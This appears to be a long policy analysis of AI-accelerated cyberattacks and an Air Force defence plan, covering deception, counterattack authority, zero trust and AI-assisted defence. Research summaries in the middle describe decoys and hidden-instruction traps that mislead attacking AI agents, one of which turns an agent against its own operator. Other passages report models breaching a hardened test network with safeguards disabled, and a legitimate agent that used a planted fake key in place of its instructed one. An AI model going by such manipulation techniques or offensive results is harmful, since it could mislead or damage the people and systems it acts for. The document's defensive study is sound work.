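Attackers can start with networks that defenders have ranked as low priority. If the nuclear networks get the best sensors and teams, a sensible intruder starts with a contractor, a small utility or a forgotten machine and works inward. Volt Typhoon has done something similar. According to CISA's advisory, some of its victims were small organizations with limited security that served larger organizations or important locations. The group also hid its traffic by passing it through outdated home and small-office routers, which are unlikely to appear on any list of critical infrastructure.

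Those who favor ranking reply that nobody can defend everything. "We're not gonna be able to sensor everything," Hensley said in 2025, and he wanted sensors placed to protect the key nodes. Morales Torres likewise wants the Air Force to strengthen the systems whose loss would stop its aircraft first and to rehearse working without the rest. Without a ranking, the same number of analysts would handle alerts in the order they arrived, which is a worse way to set priorities.

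The reply is convincing up to a point, and mission threads partly answer the objection because they can rank a small water utility highly if an important base depends on its water. But a thread includes only what a mission needs, and an old printer server that no mission needs may still be connected to an important machine. The command therefore has to ask what would stop if each system failed and what an intruder could reach from it. Microsegmentation can limit how far an intruder spreads.

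Cheap AI strengthens the objection. Ranking used to work partly because attackers had to choose their targets too, and a skilled team would not spend a month on a town's water utility. AISI calculated that each attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19, so an attacker could try 500 small utilities for about $600. Many attempts would fail, but the attacker would not need to know in advance which utilities served a base.

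Ranking makes most sense for allocating scarce resources, such as hunting teams, sensors and replacement equipment. Changing default passwords and taking controllers off the public internet would have stopped most of the July attacks, and neither measure is scarce. The Air Force can require both on all its own networks, however low a system ranks, and can ask the same of the utilities it signs agreements with. It could begin with the contractors who set up the equipment. The FBI found that several victims had similar setups from outside suppliers, so an attacker who had broken into one could use the same method on the supplier's other customers.

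## Proactive Cost Imposition: disruption, deception and striking back

An attacker who can try hundreds of small utilities for about a dollar each loses very little when one attempt fails. Under the plan's third line of effort, Proactive Cost Imposition, the command tries to make attackers lose more when they fail. The two public accounts of how it would do this differ considerably.

### Two accounts of the same effort

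In the official release, Guzman writes that the command will quickly detect, disrupt and mitigate malicious activity to deny adversaries the "time, access, and freedom of maneuver" they need. Air Force units could do all of that within their own networks. Hensley went further on stage, asking how the command could "message" adversaries, confuse them, divert them to waste their time, and "attack them for attacking us", according to Breaking Defense. The published account includes no answers from him.

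Outsiders cannot tell what explains the difference. It may be caution, since a public affairs office has good reason not to announce counterattacks. Or the written plan may contain only the defensive measures, in which case Hensley was probably drawing on the undisclosed offensive plan of 2025.

The release's wording doesn't settle the question either. "Freedom of maneuver" sounds like something an intruder has inside an Air Force network, but Rudd used the phrase in his April 2026 Senate testimony for what his teams take away from adversaries "around the globe". If the release describes the whole effort, the effort adds little to Harden, whose units already find and remove intruders. If Hensley's version is right, the command needs other people's permission for the most aggressive part.

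### Eviction

Evicting intruders forces them to work to get back in. Defenders usually try to find every stolen account and hidden program before closing them all together, because an intruder who notices one closing will switch to another. Eviction hurts patient intruders more, but they are also the hardest to find. A group like Volt Typhoon loses access it spent years maintaining, while a criminal who got in with a cheap AI run can start another.

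Software can evict an intruder quickly once it has a reliable signal. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set up a fake login service on a cloud server and connected its alarm to the system that controlled access to some records. An attacker who already held a valid access token tried the fake login. The system was refusing the token within 303 milliseconds of the start of that login, while a legitimate user's 100 requests all succeeded. This was a single run in a small laboratory setup, and the system recognized attackers by their network address, so someone with a second address could have started again. Still, 303 milliseconds is much shorter than the fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded, which took 27 seconds.

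### Decoys and false data

The fake login service is a honeypot, a system whose only purpose is to attract intruders. A honeytoken is the same idea applied to data, such as a false password left in a file. Legitimate users have no reason to touch either, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. Researchers have recently tested whether these traps work on AI agents, which act on the text they find.

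Bait alone does not seem to work on good agents. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave four AI models three tries at each of 15 web applications with known flaws. With no defenses in place, the models broke into the application in 29 of the 60 model-application pairs. After the researchers planted 13 fixed tricks from earlier work, some of it published in 2025, including misleading files and hidden instructions, the models still broke into the real application in 29 pairs. Agents ignored six of the tricks because these were unrelated to the attack in progress, and dropped another five after one or two checks.

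A decoy that grew as the agent explored it did much better. A small AI model generated each new file or password when the agent looked for it, and ordinary software kept the fake system consistent. The attacking models broke into none of the 60, although the real applications were still reachable. They spent 49.9 percent of their actions on the decoy, and 648 of their 724 claims of success rested on fake evidence.

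Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested a defense that moves attackers to an isolated copy of the application. Before the attack, an AI model read each application's source code, predicted where an attack would come and planned fake pages and passwords as bait. The defense redirected anyone who touched the bait or attacked a predicted weak spot to the copy from then on. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 applications without the defense and five with it. ARTEX, the harness that criminals have used, broke into 20 of 40 without the defense and none with it, though only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 new applications, the defense reduced ARTEX's break-ins from 15 to none.

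In 14 of the first 40 applications and 12 of the 20 new ones, ARTEX's exploits still worked, but on the copy. This suggests a way to protect software that nobody can patch, which could be useful to the Air Force. However, the defenders had the source code, which the owner of an old product may not have, and each test involved one web application, not a network. The tests also never required the system to recognize an attacker who came back under another identity.

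It is unclear how much of the benefit came from deception. In 17 of the 31 valid runs on the first set, the system identified ARTEX because it attacked a predicted weak spot, before it took any bait. Blocking ARTEX at that point might have worked just as well, but Roh and colleagues did not test this.

Ghifiardi made a similar comparison using a much weaker attacker, an AI model with only 4 billion parameters. When a web page leaked a real key, the model stole records in all 20 sessions. With the page removed, it stole nothing in 20 sessions. With a fake key on the page, it also stole nothing, and it was detected and lost its access in 19 of 20 sessions. Removing the page was therefore enough to prevent the theft, while the fake key also helped detect the attacker. In an earlier run, a slightly larger model went directly to a genuine leaked key and ignored decoys placed elsewhere.

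Taking the bait does not always hinder an agent. In the security challenges of *AgentLSD* (2026), three models took the bait in 39 to 57 percent of runs. DeepSeek-V4 took it most often, but solved 87 percent of the challenges when it did and 85 percent when it did not. GPT-OSS 120B solved only 28 percent when it took the bait, compared with 65 percent when it did not.

Attackers can also tell their agents to expect traps. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an agent called Rouxii recognized 97 percent of common honeypots when its instructions included clues, and 19 percent without them. Wang and colleagues tried Rouxii against their growing decoy. It broke into none of the 15 applications, compared with three when there was no defense, but it was harder to fool than an unwarned agent using the same model. 77.6 percent of Rouxii's claims rested on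 fake evidence, compared with 96.5 percent of the unwarned agent's.

False data may harm a spy more than lost time does. In 30 of 110 valid runs against decoys, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine, and in 20 of these it had not broken into anything. An intelligence service that received such reports would have to check the rest of its stolen data too. Better agents may report planted secrets less often, since Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted one in 80 runs.

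Decoys can also catch friendly software. One of Ghifiardi's legitimate AI agents had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the fake one, used it instead and lost its access. If the Air Force runs AI agents on its own networks, contact with a decoy will no longer be near-certain proof of an intruder.

### Public and private warnings

Publishing a sample of malicious software can make it useless to the attacker, because security companies update their products to detect it and the attacker has to build something new. Rudd told senators that Cyber Command carried out more than two dozen "hunt forward" missions in 2025, in which its personnel search a partner country's networks for intruders. These missions often end with the release of malware samples. The command also exchanges information with more than 100 companies, which Rudd said makes adversaries' campaigns "more expensive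 for them and less consequential for us".

AI also makes public exposure less damaging to attackers. If one developer can write a toolkit like VoidLink in under a week, losing it sets them back much less than losing several months' work.

In a private warning, one government tells another what it has found and what will happen if the activity continues. The recipient can back down without embarrassment, but the public seldom learns whether it did. To work, either kind of warning has to reach someone who believes the threat and can stop the attack. The Council on Foreign Relations criticized the White House's 2026 cyber strategy for taking a combative tone while not mentioning China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Even a specific warning may fail, as the 2024 advisory on Volt Typhoon did.

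### Who may order a counterattack

Hensley can evict intruders and plant decoys on Air Force networks as part of his job, but he needs higher authority to break into an adversary's computer. According to *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026), the military gained the power in 2018 to run cyber operations as a traditional military activity. Operations with this status are exempt from the rules for covert action, which require the president's written approval. NSPM-13, a classified presidential memorandum from the same year, also let the president delegate some decisions to the defense secretary.

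How far down that authority now extends is not public. Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, said in September 2026 that her single priority was a more robust set of capabilities "for the secretary and the president", which suggests the important decisions remain with those two. Rudd told the Senate that the new national strategy "affords additional operational latitude" for cyber operations, but did not say what commanders may now do that they could not before.

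Once the order is given, Cyber Command carries it out. Hensley may take part as commander of its Air Force headquarters, but not as the owner of the attacked network. That headquarters does not support the Indo-Pacific Command, so the response to a Chinese attack on an Air Force base could well come from a different service's headquarters.

It would also have to wait behind other operations. "The demand far exceeds the supply we have," Sutton said of cyber operations. Rudd called his forces ready but "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment".

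The most recent known change in authority does not directly help Hensley. On 12 August 2026, two weeks before Hensley's speech, President Trump signed a memorandum creating a program for private-sector hacking (Chertoff, 2026, *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*). It lets vetted American companies operate against foreign criminal groups, but not against hackers directed by a state (Stanciuc, 2026, *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*). The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice oversee the program, not the military (Robles, 2026, *The feds want private companies to take the fight to cybercriminals*).

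That exclusion will be hard to apply. Rudd said that the Kremlin encourages, or at least tolerates, criminals who "indirectly serve state purposes". Before acting, a company would have to know whether the criminals it was dealing with were among them.

The Pentagon was preparing its own cyber strategy, the first since 2023. In *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 2 September that officials had previewed an emphasis on offensive operations and AI.

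### Persistent engagement

Hensley's idea resembles "persistent engagement", a doctrine that Cyber Command adopted in 2018. Attacks on networks happen every day, and most are too small to justify a war, so the doctrine's supporters argue that threats of punishment, the basis of nuclear deterrence, cannot prevent them. Cyber Command instead tries to hinder its rivals continuously by finding and exposing their tools and disrupting their operations as close to the source as it can.

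Much of what Rudd described in his April testimony fits the term, though he did not use it. He said the command was in "daily contact" with malicious actors and was countering Chinese attempts to "burrow into" American infrastructure. Its national mission force has deployed more than 100 times in recent years, to over 30 countries.

Confusing and diverting attackers fits this doctrine well, because a defender can do both continuously. "Attack them for attacking us" is closer to retaliation, which follows a particular attack and is meant to discourage the next one. An operation against an attacker's server could serve both the doctrine and retaliation, but retaliation works only if the attacker knows who did it and why.

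### When raising costs fails

Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, provide a simple way to test the logic. An attack is worth continuing as long as

p × q × V > C

where p is the attacker's estimate of the chance of reaching the target, q is how genuine and useful the attacker expects the result to be (from 0 to 1), V is what the target is worth to the attacker and C is the cost of the operation.

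Suppose a criminal has a 2 percent chance of stealing data worth $2,000. The attempt is worth $40 on average if the data is genuine. With a model that costs $1.19 per run, a decoy that absorbs half of the agent's actions would roughly double the cost to $2.38, and the attack would still be well worth trying. To make it unprofitable without raising the cost, defenders would have to cut the chance of success by 97 percent. In tests by Roh and colleagues, the decoys and the isolated copy cut Claude Opus 4.8's successes by 81 percent and ARTEX's to zero. Deception therefore has to work mainly by making attacks fail when runs cost this little, because the extra spending hardly matters to the attacker.

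(The example leaves out the attacker's own time. Someone who has to check false reports by hand may give up sooner than these figures suggest.)

Deception can cost the defender more than the attacker. Wang and colleagues calculated that building their decoy with leading commercial models would cost $0.72 to $3.61 per attack. They avoided these fees by running a small model on their own hardware. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues cut the computing needed for their honeypot by about 63 percent, but they have not yet measured what it costs an attacker, so nobody knows whether it costs the attacker more than the defender.

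Under their formula, cost imposition works poorly against a determined state. If V is practically unlimited, as it may be for a government preparing for war, no decoy can make C large enough. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues conclude that deception can then only delay the attacker and gather intelligence. They do expect deception to discourage opportunistic attackers, who have little reason to insist on one victim.

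To strike back, defenders also need to know who attacked them. Pasquini and colleagues designed traps that make an agent reveal what software it is running. They identified the right model out of 15 about 90 percent of the time and the right harness out of four 92 percent of the time. This helps defenders link attacks to one another and choose countermeasures, but it does not identify the person responsible. Thousands of people may have ARTEX and a DeepSeek model, since governments and individuals alike can download both.

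Even when investigators trace an attack to a machine, it may belong to another victim. Rudd said that foreign adversaries frequently work through American-owned networks without the owners' knowledge. Damaging one of those networks would harm an innocent company and raise legal questions about military action at home. An attacker who had rented the machine could rent another and run a copy of a downloaded model on it.

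Some decoys strike back automatically. Pasquini and colleagues describe one that leads an attacking AI agent to compromise its own operator's computer, and another that plants booby-trapped files for the attacker to steal. Such decoys would at least be fast enough to respond to an AI-run attack. But the researchers consider them a form of hacking back, and they could hit a third party's machine that the attacker is using as easily as any other weapon could. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues rule out retaliation altogether.

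### Escalation and initiative

The main objection to striking back is that it may escalate the conflict. A country that finds American operators in its networks cannot easily tell whether they came to stop one attack or to prepare a larger one. It may retaliate, possibly against a town's water plant instead of a well-defended base. Iran has threatened to answer American military strikes with cyber activity, according to GovCIO Media's *CYBERCOM 2.0 Seeks to ‘Deny Adversaries Freedom of Maneuver’*. The risk is greater when the attacker's identity is uncertain, because the United States could strike a country that wasn't responsible. Coker (2026) reported in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* that the August memorandum on private companies drew warnings about both escalation and attribution.

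Supporters reply that passive defense lets the attacker choose the time and target and try again after every failure. Cheap AI strengthens this argument because it lets the attacker try more often. Sutton also presents cyber operations as a way to avoid escalation, because they give leaders options "below the level of armed conflict" before resorting to physical force.

Volt Typhoon complicates the arguments both for and against going beyond defense. Years of American investigation and repair did not drive the group out of the country's utilities, which supports doing more than defending. But Cyber Command had been practicing persistent engagement since 2018, and the group kept its access for much of that time. It may have done more without that pressure, but the evidence that could settle the question is classified.

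The argument about initiative is most convincing for operations that disrupt an attacker's preparations, when the Air Force knows whose machines it is targeting and has time to get approval. It is less convincing for Hensley's "attack them for attacking us". If an AI agent can get through a network in a few hours, it may well finish before anyone has confirmed who sent it, let alone asked the defense secretary for permission to respond.

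## Defensive Architecture Design: zero trust, identity checks and segmentation

Under Defensive Architecture Design, the plan's fourth line of effort, the Air Force would build more barriers inside its networks. These barriers can stop an intruder before anyone knows who is behind the attack. They work however fast the attack is, and defenders need no permission to build them. Breaking Defense lists four examples: zero trust; identity, credential and access management (ICAM); multifactor authentication (MFA); and microsegmentation. They are meant to verify users properly and to keep an intruder who does get in from reaching anything valuable, "even if it's an AI agent".

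### How the four elements fit together

Older networks put most of their protection at the outer edge, so someone who has logged in at the base or through an approved remote connection can reach many systems with few further checks. Zero trust drops the assumption that anyone inside the network is safe.

Suppose a mechanic at an air base tries to open an aircraft's maintenance record. In a zero trust network, software first checks that mechanics may read the record, that this mechanic logged in with more than a password, and that the laptop belongs to the Air Force and has its latest patches. It may also compare the request with what this mechanic usually does. If the request passes, the software opens a temporary connection to the maintenance system. The mechanic still can't reach the payroll server, even if both systems are in the same rack.

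This design is weakest against an intruder who controls the mechanic's laptop while the mechanic is logged in. Every check then passes, because the account, the machine and perhaps the time of day are all as expected. Zero trust limits the intruder to what the mechanic could do. That is a big improvement, but it would be much smaller if the victim were a network administrator.

Identity, credential and access management (ICAM) maintains the records that identity checks rely on. It covers creating accounts, issuing cards and passwords, setting permissions and closing accounts when people leave. Limiting an account's permissions makes it harder for an intruder who takes over the account to gain higher privileges. ICAM usually fails through neglect, as when people change jobs and keep their old permissions, or a program runs for years under an account that nobody owns. The system that manages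 the accounts is also a target, which is why Volt Typhoon goes after account databases. An intruder who takes over that system can grant any permission to any account, and the software that checks requests will accept it as valid.

MFA requires a second kind of proof in addition to a password, such as a smart card or a code from a phone. It is most useful at the start of an intrusion, when someone tries to log in with a stolen password, and it can stop the same intruder again at later logins. Attackers have several ways around it:

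- A fake login page can pass the victim's password and code on to the real site within seconds.
- An attacker can send approval requests to the victim's phone until the victim gets tired and accepts one.
- After a login, the browser keeps a token that proves the user has already passed the checks, and a thief who copies the token may not have to log in at all.
- An exploit can avoid the login completely. The PHP2Shell flaws let attackers run programs on a server without having an account.

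Phishing-resistant login methods, such as smart cards and passkeys (digital keys stored on the user's device), defeat a fake login page because their responses work only on the real site. After a practice attack on an American infrastructure organization, CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* urged software makers to require MFA for privileged users, ideally phishing-resistant, and to eliminate default passwords. The military has issued smart cards for years, so a stolen password alone is often useless on its main office networks. The danger is greater on older systems that can't read the cards and with accounts that belong to programs, which can't use them.

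Microsegmentation rules determine which zones of a network may contact which others, and for what purpose. Because the rules apply to connections rather than people, they still hinder lateral movement after an attacker has passed the identity checks with a stolen account. Microsegmentation fails when the rules are too permissive.

### One stolen password and 1,000 machines

On a flat network of 1,000 machines, which has no internal barriers, an intruder who logs in to one machine with a stolen password can try to reach the other 999. If the owner divides the network into 50 isolated zones of 20 machines, the intruder can reach only 19 others, or about 2 percent as many.

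Reaching a machine doesn't mean controlling it. Suppose that 5 percent of the machines have a flaw that the intruder can exploit. On the flat network, about 50 of the 999 would be vulnerable, so the intruder is practically certain to find one. Among 19 neighbors there would be one on average, and a 38 percent chance of none at all (0.95 multiplied by itself 19 times). In that case the intruder is stuck until something changes. (This assumes that the flaws are spread at random. In practice, machines in one zone often run the same software, so a zone tends to be either entirely safe or entirely vulnerable.)

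Complete isolation is seldom possible, because machines need patches, backups and email from outside their zone. Suppose the owner allows each zone to open connections to just two others. An intruder can then enter two more zones by crossing one boundary, up to four more by crossing a second, and so on. Five crossings could open up to 63 zones, counting the first, which is more than the network has, so rules that look strict may still leave every machine within five crossings of every other.

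Those five steps still help the defenders, because each crossing is another chance to notice the intruder. A monitoring team with a 20 percent chance of catching each crossing will catch an intruder who needs five of them 67 percent of the time, but someone has to be watching and able to respond.

Shared administrator accounts can undo all of these protections. If a technician saves work by setting the same administrator password on all 1,000 machines and lets administrators connect to any zone from anywhere, the intruder can break into one machine, copy the password from its memory and log in to the other 999, whatever zone they are in. Setting a different password on each machine would prevent this, as would accepting administrators' connections only from a few well-guarded workstations. Requiring a smart card for those connections would make the copied password useless by itself.

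One bad rule can do similar damage. A backup server often has permission to contact every zone because it copies data from all of them. If the intruder's zone can reach that server and the server has an exploitable flaw, the intruder can cross that one boundary, take over the server and use it to contact every other zone.

Mistakes like this are hard to avoid. With 50 zones there are 2,450 possible directions of traffic (50 × 49), and someone has to decide what to allow in each. If the staff get 99.9 percent of them right, two or three will still be wrong. Rules that are too strict block legitimate traffic, so staff are under constant pressure to add temporary exceptions, which they may then forget to remove. An AI agent can test every connection it can reach, so it could find mistakes that a human intruder might miss.

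An organization must also be able to respond when an intruder runs into these barriers. In an exercise, CISA (2024) attacked a federal civilian agency and found that it had too few controls to prevent or detect the intrusion. CISA recommended robust segmentation to impede lateral movement, but it also found that bureaucratic processes and decentralized teams had hindered the agency's defenders. Hensley first wanted his plan to solve a similar problem.

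### The 2027 deadline

The Pentagon published a zero trust strategy in 2022. Its implementation plan requires every part of the department to reach a baseline "target level" by the end of fiscal year 2027 (30 September 2027). *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025), a slide deck from the Pentagon's zero trust office, gives fiscal 2027 as the date for unclassified and secret IT systems to reach the target level and fiscal 2032 for the stricter "advanced level". For operational technology (OT), the dates are 2030 and 2033, both marked "notional".

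Sources disagree about the zero trust deadline for operational technology (OT). According to the Association of Defense Communities' *Air Force Moving Forward with Zero Trust Cyber Policy from Pentagon* (2025), the services must also apply zero trust principles to OT by the end of 2027. If Resnick's later date is right, the controls on a base's fuel pumps may lag about three years behind those on its office computers.

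There are good reasons for OT to take longer. An Air Force official quoted by the Association of Defense Communities said such systems are "typically not connected, so you can't see them every day". Many small industrial controllers can't run the software that would check each request, so engineers must put a separate device in front of them. An identity check that wrongly rejects an operator can also be dangerous at a fuel depot, rather than merely a nuisance as on a laptop.

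DefenseScoop reported that the Air Force's own strategy also aims for "intermediate maturity" by the end of fiscal 2028, a year after the Pentagon's deadline. The executive summary promises simpler access for airmen and higher costs for adversaries, so this line of effort uses similar language to the third.

Official accounts describe a good deal of activity. On 1 April 2025 the office in charge held an eight-hour review for senior leaders, having worked with more than 100 people across the department. Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive* names microsegmentation and the installation of new network gateways among the "high-impact activities". For fiscal 2026, the Air Force set more specific goals, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force Establishes Zero Trust Portfolio Management Office*:

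- introduce a single login system for all networks, from intelligence platforms to local Wi-Fi
- block software that lacks a verified list of its components
- combine sensor data from utilities and equipment with the tools that monitor IT
- run two practice attacks a year, one on mission systems and one on administrative networks
- make zero trust a condition for certifying aircraft systems.

A scorecard tracks, among other things, how quickly the service contains threats and how reliably it verifies devices. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026, but no scorecard results are public.

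Two practice attacks a year also look too few. At AISI's doubling rate of 4.7 months, the length of tasks AI models can handle grows about 2.4-fold in the six months between practice attacks, so a network that passed in January might face a much better attacker by July.

The Air Force also wants systems to shut down or isolate themselves when they fail, rather than fall back to an unsecured state, Defense-Aerospace reported. Otherwise, an intruder could get in by disabling a security check. But this design creates a new way to stop a mission. An attacker who can't get past the identity system might still be able to crash it, which would keep mechanics from opening maintenance records. A base cut off from the rest of the network would need a local copy of the identity system to keep working, and the Air Force would have to protect every copy.

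In late 2026, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides networks and IT services across the Pentagon, was still looking for a company to build a prototype of a department-wide ICAM system. DISA calls that system "the critical first layer" of its zero trust design, Mitchell (2026) reported in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* on 9 November, less than 11 months before the deadline. The services can run their own identity systems, so the Air Force need not wait for this one. But if each service has its own, a user from one will be harder to verify on another's network.

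DISA's director, Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, argued that the military can't move fast enough without a standard architecture and better training (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*). Standardization would let a defender trained at one base work at another, and let the same automatic response run at both. But a flaw in the standard product would then exist everywhere.

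Progress toward zero trust varies between organizations. Jeanette Duncan, chief information officer of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, said that "not everybody moved out at the same rate that we did", MeriTalk reported. *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* (Hochenberg, 2026) describes an AI tool the Army built to speed up its own transition.

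The most relevant recent audit is *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. It examined the zero trust plans of 22 civilian agencies, but not the military's, and found that, as of August 2026, only five agencies had addressed all the federal guidance GAO checked. The other 17 gave reasons that included too little staff and money. GAO judged only the agencies' plans, so even the five may not have well-protected networks. The Pentagon began with a central strategy and a firm deadline, which may have helped it, but its networks are also larger and older than most.

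In early December 2026, a data breach was reported at Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud-computing platform. Experts quoted in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) said it showed that zero trust is "a moving target, not an end state". A breach doesn't prove that the design is wrong. The intruder could have used a system that the new controls did not yet cover, or a valid account with too many permissions. Meeting the Air Force's deadline would fix only the first of these problems.

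### The Zero Energy test

In the same week, AISI published the hardest test so far of whether a well-built network can keep out an AI agent. Its Zero Energy range imitates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI's earlier range, the designers did not deliberately leave a weak route for the model to find. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models got through in every completed run, using unintended attack paths. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, failed every time.

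According to Constantin, the designers built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The work took five months. It included threat modeling, which means listing how an attacker might get in and closing those routes in advance, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, after an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The samples are small, but a model with an 80 percent chance of success on each run would succeed 12 times in a row only about 7 percent of the time. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so the difference between the models may be smaller than it looks.

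Both Astra models did what AISI called "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen models do on its ranges before. They formed ideas about where the network might be weak, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. This matters for segmentation because an attacker that experiments is not limited to exploiting known kinds of mistake and can find the two or three wrong rules among 2,450.

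It is less clear how closely the range resembled a zero trust network. It had automated security controls and followed many recommended defensive practices, but AISI does not present it as a test of zero trust, and neither Thesis9 nor KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports how finely the network was divided or how often it checked identities. The range had no real users, so there was nobody to trick into approving a login and no normal behavior to compare with an intruder's. It also had no cloud systems and was smaller than most company networks. A larger network would give the models more openings but take longer to explore.

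A configuration mistake brought the test closer to the situation zero trust is meant for. It gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. In effect, they began with a foothold inside the network, which zero trust designers assume an intruder will gain. In the next version of the range, AISI will test starting points outside and inside the network separately. The mistake also suggests that configuration errors are hard to avoid in any defense, since specialists spent five months on a small network meant to be secure and still made one.

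The biggest difference from a military network is that no security team was watching the range, so the result does not show whether the models could have avoided detection or kept their access once someone began to respond. Irregular's September comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol gives some reason to think they would have struggled. Success in finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85 percent with Sol to 100 percent with Astra, but success in evading detection rose only from 51 to 52 percent. If that holds on whole networks, the models have become much better at getting past barriers but hardly any better at hiding.

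Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra's observed abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Less than three months later, the same model had solved a range that headlines called hardened. Both findings can be true, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. The Air Force would need to know which of these targets its networks resemble more, and a practice attack with a model of this class would show this better than a compliance checklist.

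GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours gives a monitoring team plenty of time to react if it can spot the model's activity. At the rate Hensley gave in 2024, Air Forces Cyber would receive about 1.6 million alerts in those hours, and the team would have to pick out the few that came from the model. Barriers also help with this, because an agent that keeps running into them produces failed connections that an ordinary user seldom would, and these are easier to pick out than a successful login.

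The median cost of a successful run was $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, attacking 500 small utilities would cost $84,000, while 500 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro on an easier range would cost about $600. Good architecture therefore raises costs for criminals who attack many targets in search of a weak one. The added cost would not deter a government that wanted to get into a particular Air Force network, and the cost of a successful run fell by 61 percent from one model to the next.

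For now, few attackers can use the Astra models in this way. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled. Thesis9 reported that OpenAI added tighter safeguards before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and gives a more permissive version only to approved security specialists. AISI's results are better evidence of what attackers will have once a comparable model is available to download than of what they have now.

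### The British advice

The NCSC responded on the same day, 1 December, with a blog post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The agency warned readers not to take the result as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", but thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that do not meet the government's basic security standards. It thought such attacks would probably be detectable. It also said that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date.

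KBY Technologies sets out the NCSC's three priorities. The first is the part of a network that faces the internet. Owners should disconnect whatever does not need to face the internet, move much of the rest behind identity checks or a corporate VPN (an encrypted remote connection), monitor it continuously and patch it "within hours (rather than days)", which is stricter than the three days CISA now allows for the most dangerous flaws. However, the device that runs a VPN then becomes the target, as Volt Typhoon has shown.

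The second priority is old equipment. Owners of internet-facing systems that can't be scanned, patched or monitored should plan to replace or remove them, and until then assume that someone may already have broken in. For the Air Force, this would mean treating some of its unsupported equipment as hostile. Microsegmentation is most valuable for such machines, which would go in a zone of their own where they can reach as little as possible.

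The third covers everything else. The NCSC recommends passkeys where possible and other forms of MFA where not, especially for administrators and remote users. It also advises organizations to remove unsupported software, keep tested backups and rehearse their response to an attack. The agency acknowledged that none of this advice was new. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that a week earlier, the agency had described a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, most prominently with ARTEX, and said that none of the weaknesses involved were novel.

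The standard advice is still right against attackers who exploit common mistakes, as nearly all now do. The case for it is weaker against a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, because the designers of Zero Energy had followed much of it. Passkeys and zones are more likely to delay such a model than to keep it out, and the delay helps only an organization that can find and remove an intruder within hours.

The NCSC expects downloadable models to reach comparable ability during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months behind the leading models. At that pace, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between March and May 2027. The Pentagon's deadline for IT is at least four months later, and Resnick's notional date for OT is more than three years later. The department chose the first date in 2022 and had tentatively set the second by 2025, so by the NCSC's standard both rest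 on an outdated threat assessment.

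## Using AI in defense, and which decisions stay with people

Barriers that slow an intruder down help only if defenders act in time. Hensley wants defenses that "move just as fast" as AI-run attacks, but the summary of his plan Guzman published doesn't include an AI tool for this. In Breaking Defense's account, people both monitor the networks and respond to attacks. They need minutes to understand an alert, and often longer to agree on a response.

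Air Forces Cyber has some automated defenses, and the Army is building AI agents for its own. How much time these tools save depends largely on whether the software may act before a person approves.

### What AI can do for a defender

Take the supply-office computer that contacts an unfamiliar foreign server at three in the morning. AI could help with five parts of the response:

- Sorting alerts: a model compares this alert with the night's others, sets aside those with an ordinary explanation and ranks the rest.
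- Searching logs: an analyst asks which other computers have contacted the same server, and a model turns the question into a database search.
- Finding flaws: a model looks for the weakness that let the intruder in, or ideally finds it before anyone attacks.
- Proposing a response: a model writes up what probably happened and recommends a step, such as isolating the computer and resetting two passwords.
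- Isolating the machine: software cuts the computer's connections to everything except the defenders' own tools.

Only isolation changes the network, so a mistaken isolation stops somebody's work. A mistake in the other four can waste an analyst's time or hide an attack, but everything keeps running.

The Army already uses AI to search logs. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) describes NimbusAI and GuardianGPT, which let soldiers query the Army's large store of network data in plain language. Capt. Ryan Brown, who works on the platform, said that soldiers can now spend their time assessing threats the software has identified instead of searching for them, and that one analyst can "act as many". The article comes from Army Cyber Command itself and gives no figures for how many threats the software finds or misses.

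The Army's Project Gatekeeper will use AI to check vendors' code for flaws in an isolated environment before the software joins the network. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has a similar purpose outside the military. According to *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026), the Army aims to bring in new software faster. That will make its networks safer only if the AI catches at least as much as the slower checks did.

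### The race against breakout

A defender keeps an intruder on the first machine if

time to detect + time to decide + time to contain < breakout time

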